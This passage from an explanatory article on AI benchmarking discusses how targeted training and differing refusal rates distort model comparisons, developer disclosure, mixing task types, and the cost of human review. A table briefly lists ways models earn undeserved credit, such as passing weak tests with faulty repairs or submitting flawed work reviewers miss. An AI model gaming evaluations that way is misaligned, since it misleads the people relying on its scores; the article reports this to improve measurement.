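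A score can also rise because a model declines fewer questions. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76. On the questions both attempted, the first was right 17.4% of the time and the second 17.5%. Counting all questions would make the second model look much more knowledgeable. Tu and colleagues therefore want accuracy on the questions both models attempted to be reported next to the headline score.

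Testing models under equal conditions shows what each can do with the same resources, but not why. A model trained on a million practice attempts keeps that advantage even when the test conditions are identical.

### What developers could disclose

The most direct source on how a model was prepared is its developer. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for developers to disclose how much of the test data also appears in their training data. These reports would help readers discount memorised answers, but they wouldn't reveal targeted training, which requires no overlap. Developers would also have to describe the kinds of task they trained on.

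| What a developer could publish | How a reader could use it |
|---|---|
| The number of environments and practice attempts in each field | See which scores followed heavy practice |
| Which benchmarks guided the choice of training data | Give those scores less weight as signs of general ability |
| Which benchmarks the developer kept aside | Give those scores more weight |
| Attempts, harness and computing used in each test | Compare models under similar conditions |
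| Results on every benchmark in a list fixed beforehand | Notice weak results that the developer might have left out |

Even a brief statement from a developer about how it trained a model can help. DeepSeek said it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks, which made R1's small gain on SWE-bench Verified much easier to interpret. Missing results can also be informative. CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment that the developer reported no cybersecurity scores, so CAISI had to supply its own.

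Developers have reasons not to disclose which fields they train models on. Competitors could use the list to decide where to invest, and an honest developer's scores would look less impressive beside those of a rival that disclosed nothing. A list of broad categories would also leave out a lot, since "software engineering" could mean a varied set of jobs or thousands of close imitations of one benchmark. An outside auditor could inspect the training environments without publishing them and report how closely they resemble the main tests.

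Disclosing how much each model trained on a type of task wouldn't give readers a corrected score. A million attempts at contest maths might add 20 points to one model's score and five to another's, depending on the training method and what the model could already do. Readers could use the figures to identify which comparisons to distrust, but researchers would still need to give the models equal practice or test them on unfamiliar tasks to estimate the size of the error.

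### Mixing different kinds of task

People who assemble benchmark suites can reduce the distortion without help from developers by including tasks that differ in the properties that make training easy. Targeting distorts comparisons most when all the benchmarks reward the same kind of practice.

| Benchmark | How testers check the work | Images | Tools | How a model can earn undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
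| AIME | Answer key | No | No | Reaching the right number by bad reasoning |
| Humanity's Last Exam, image questions | Stored answers | Yes | Optional | Taking a shortcut, or finding the answer online |
| SWE-bench Verified | Automatic tests | No | Yes | Passing weak tests with a faulty repair |
| Remote Labor Index | Human reviewers | Often | Yes | Submitting work whose faults reviewers miss |

Using more varied benchmarks can reduce the error in the average. By the earlier calculation, the average of 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between any two has an error of 0.74. If the 12 benchmarks form four groups of three, with the same correlation inside each group and none between groups, the error falls to 0.41. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a developer with a large budget can train for all four groups, so they won't be completely unrelated.

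Separate scores for each group of tasks are more useful than a single average, which would hide the differences that a varied suite is meant to reveal. If a model leads by 15 points on text questions with answer keys but trails on everything else, it has probably had more practice on those questions or is unusually good at them. A buyer can use that result without knowing which explanation is right. Software benchmarks also need stronger tests before they are added to a suite, or models will get tool-use credit for faulty repairs.

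Tasks that are hard to train on are usually hard to score for the same reasons, which can make comparing models on them expensive. Suppose two models would pass 50% and 55% of a very large set of tasks, and a tester wants the gap to be twice its standard error. If the results are independent, each model must attempt about 800 tasks. If the tasks are maths problems that cost 3 cents per attempt, the 1,600 attempts cost $48. If each attempt instead needs three reviewers for 20 minutes each at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $96,000, not counting the cost of creating the 800 tasks.

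In practice, testers accept smaller samples. With 240 projects, a score of 16% on the Remote Labor Index has a standard error of about 2.4 points, not counting disagreement between reviewers. A benchmark of this size can show that models fail most freelance work, but it can't reliably separate two models that score 14% and 16%. Testers therefore often have to choose between a benchmark that is hard to train for and one that is precise enough to rank the leading models.

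Testers can limit the cost of human review by using automatic benchmarks for frequent comparisons and human reviewers for a small, changing sample of harder work. Better automatic judges would lower the cost further, but a judge accurate enough to replace the reviewers would also make a good verifier for training. Developers could then train models on the same kind of work, and a balanced suite would need new tasks each time they did.
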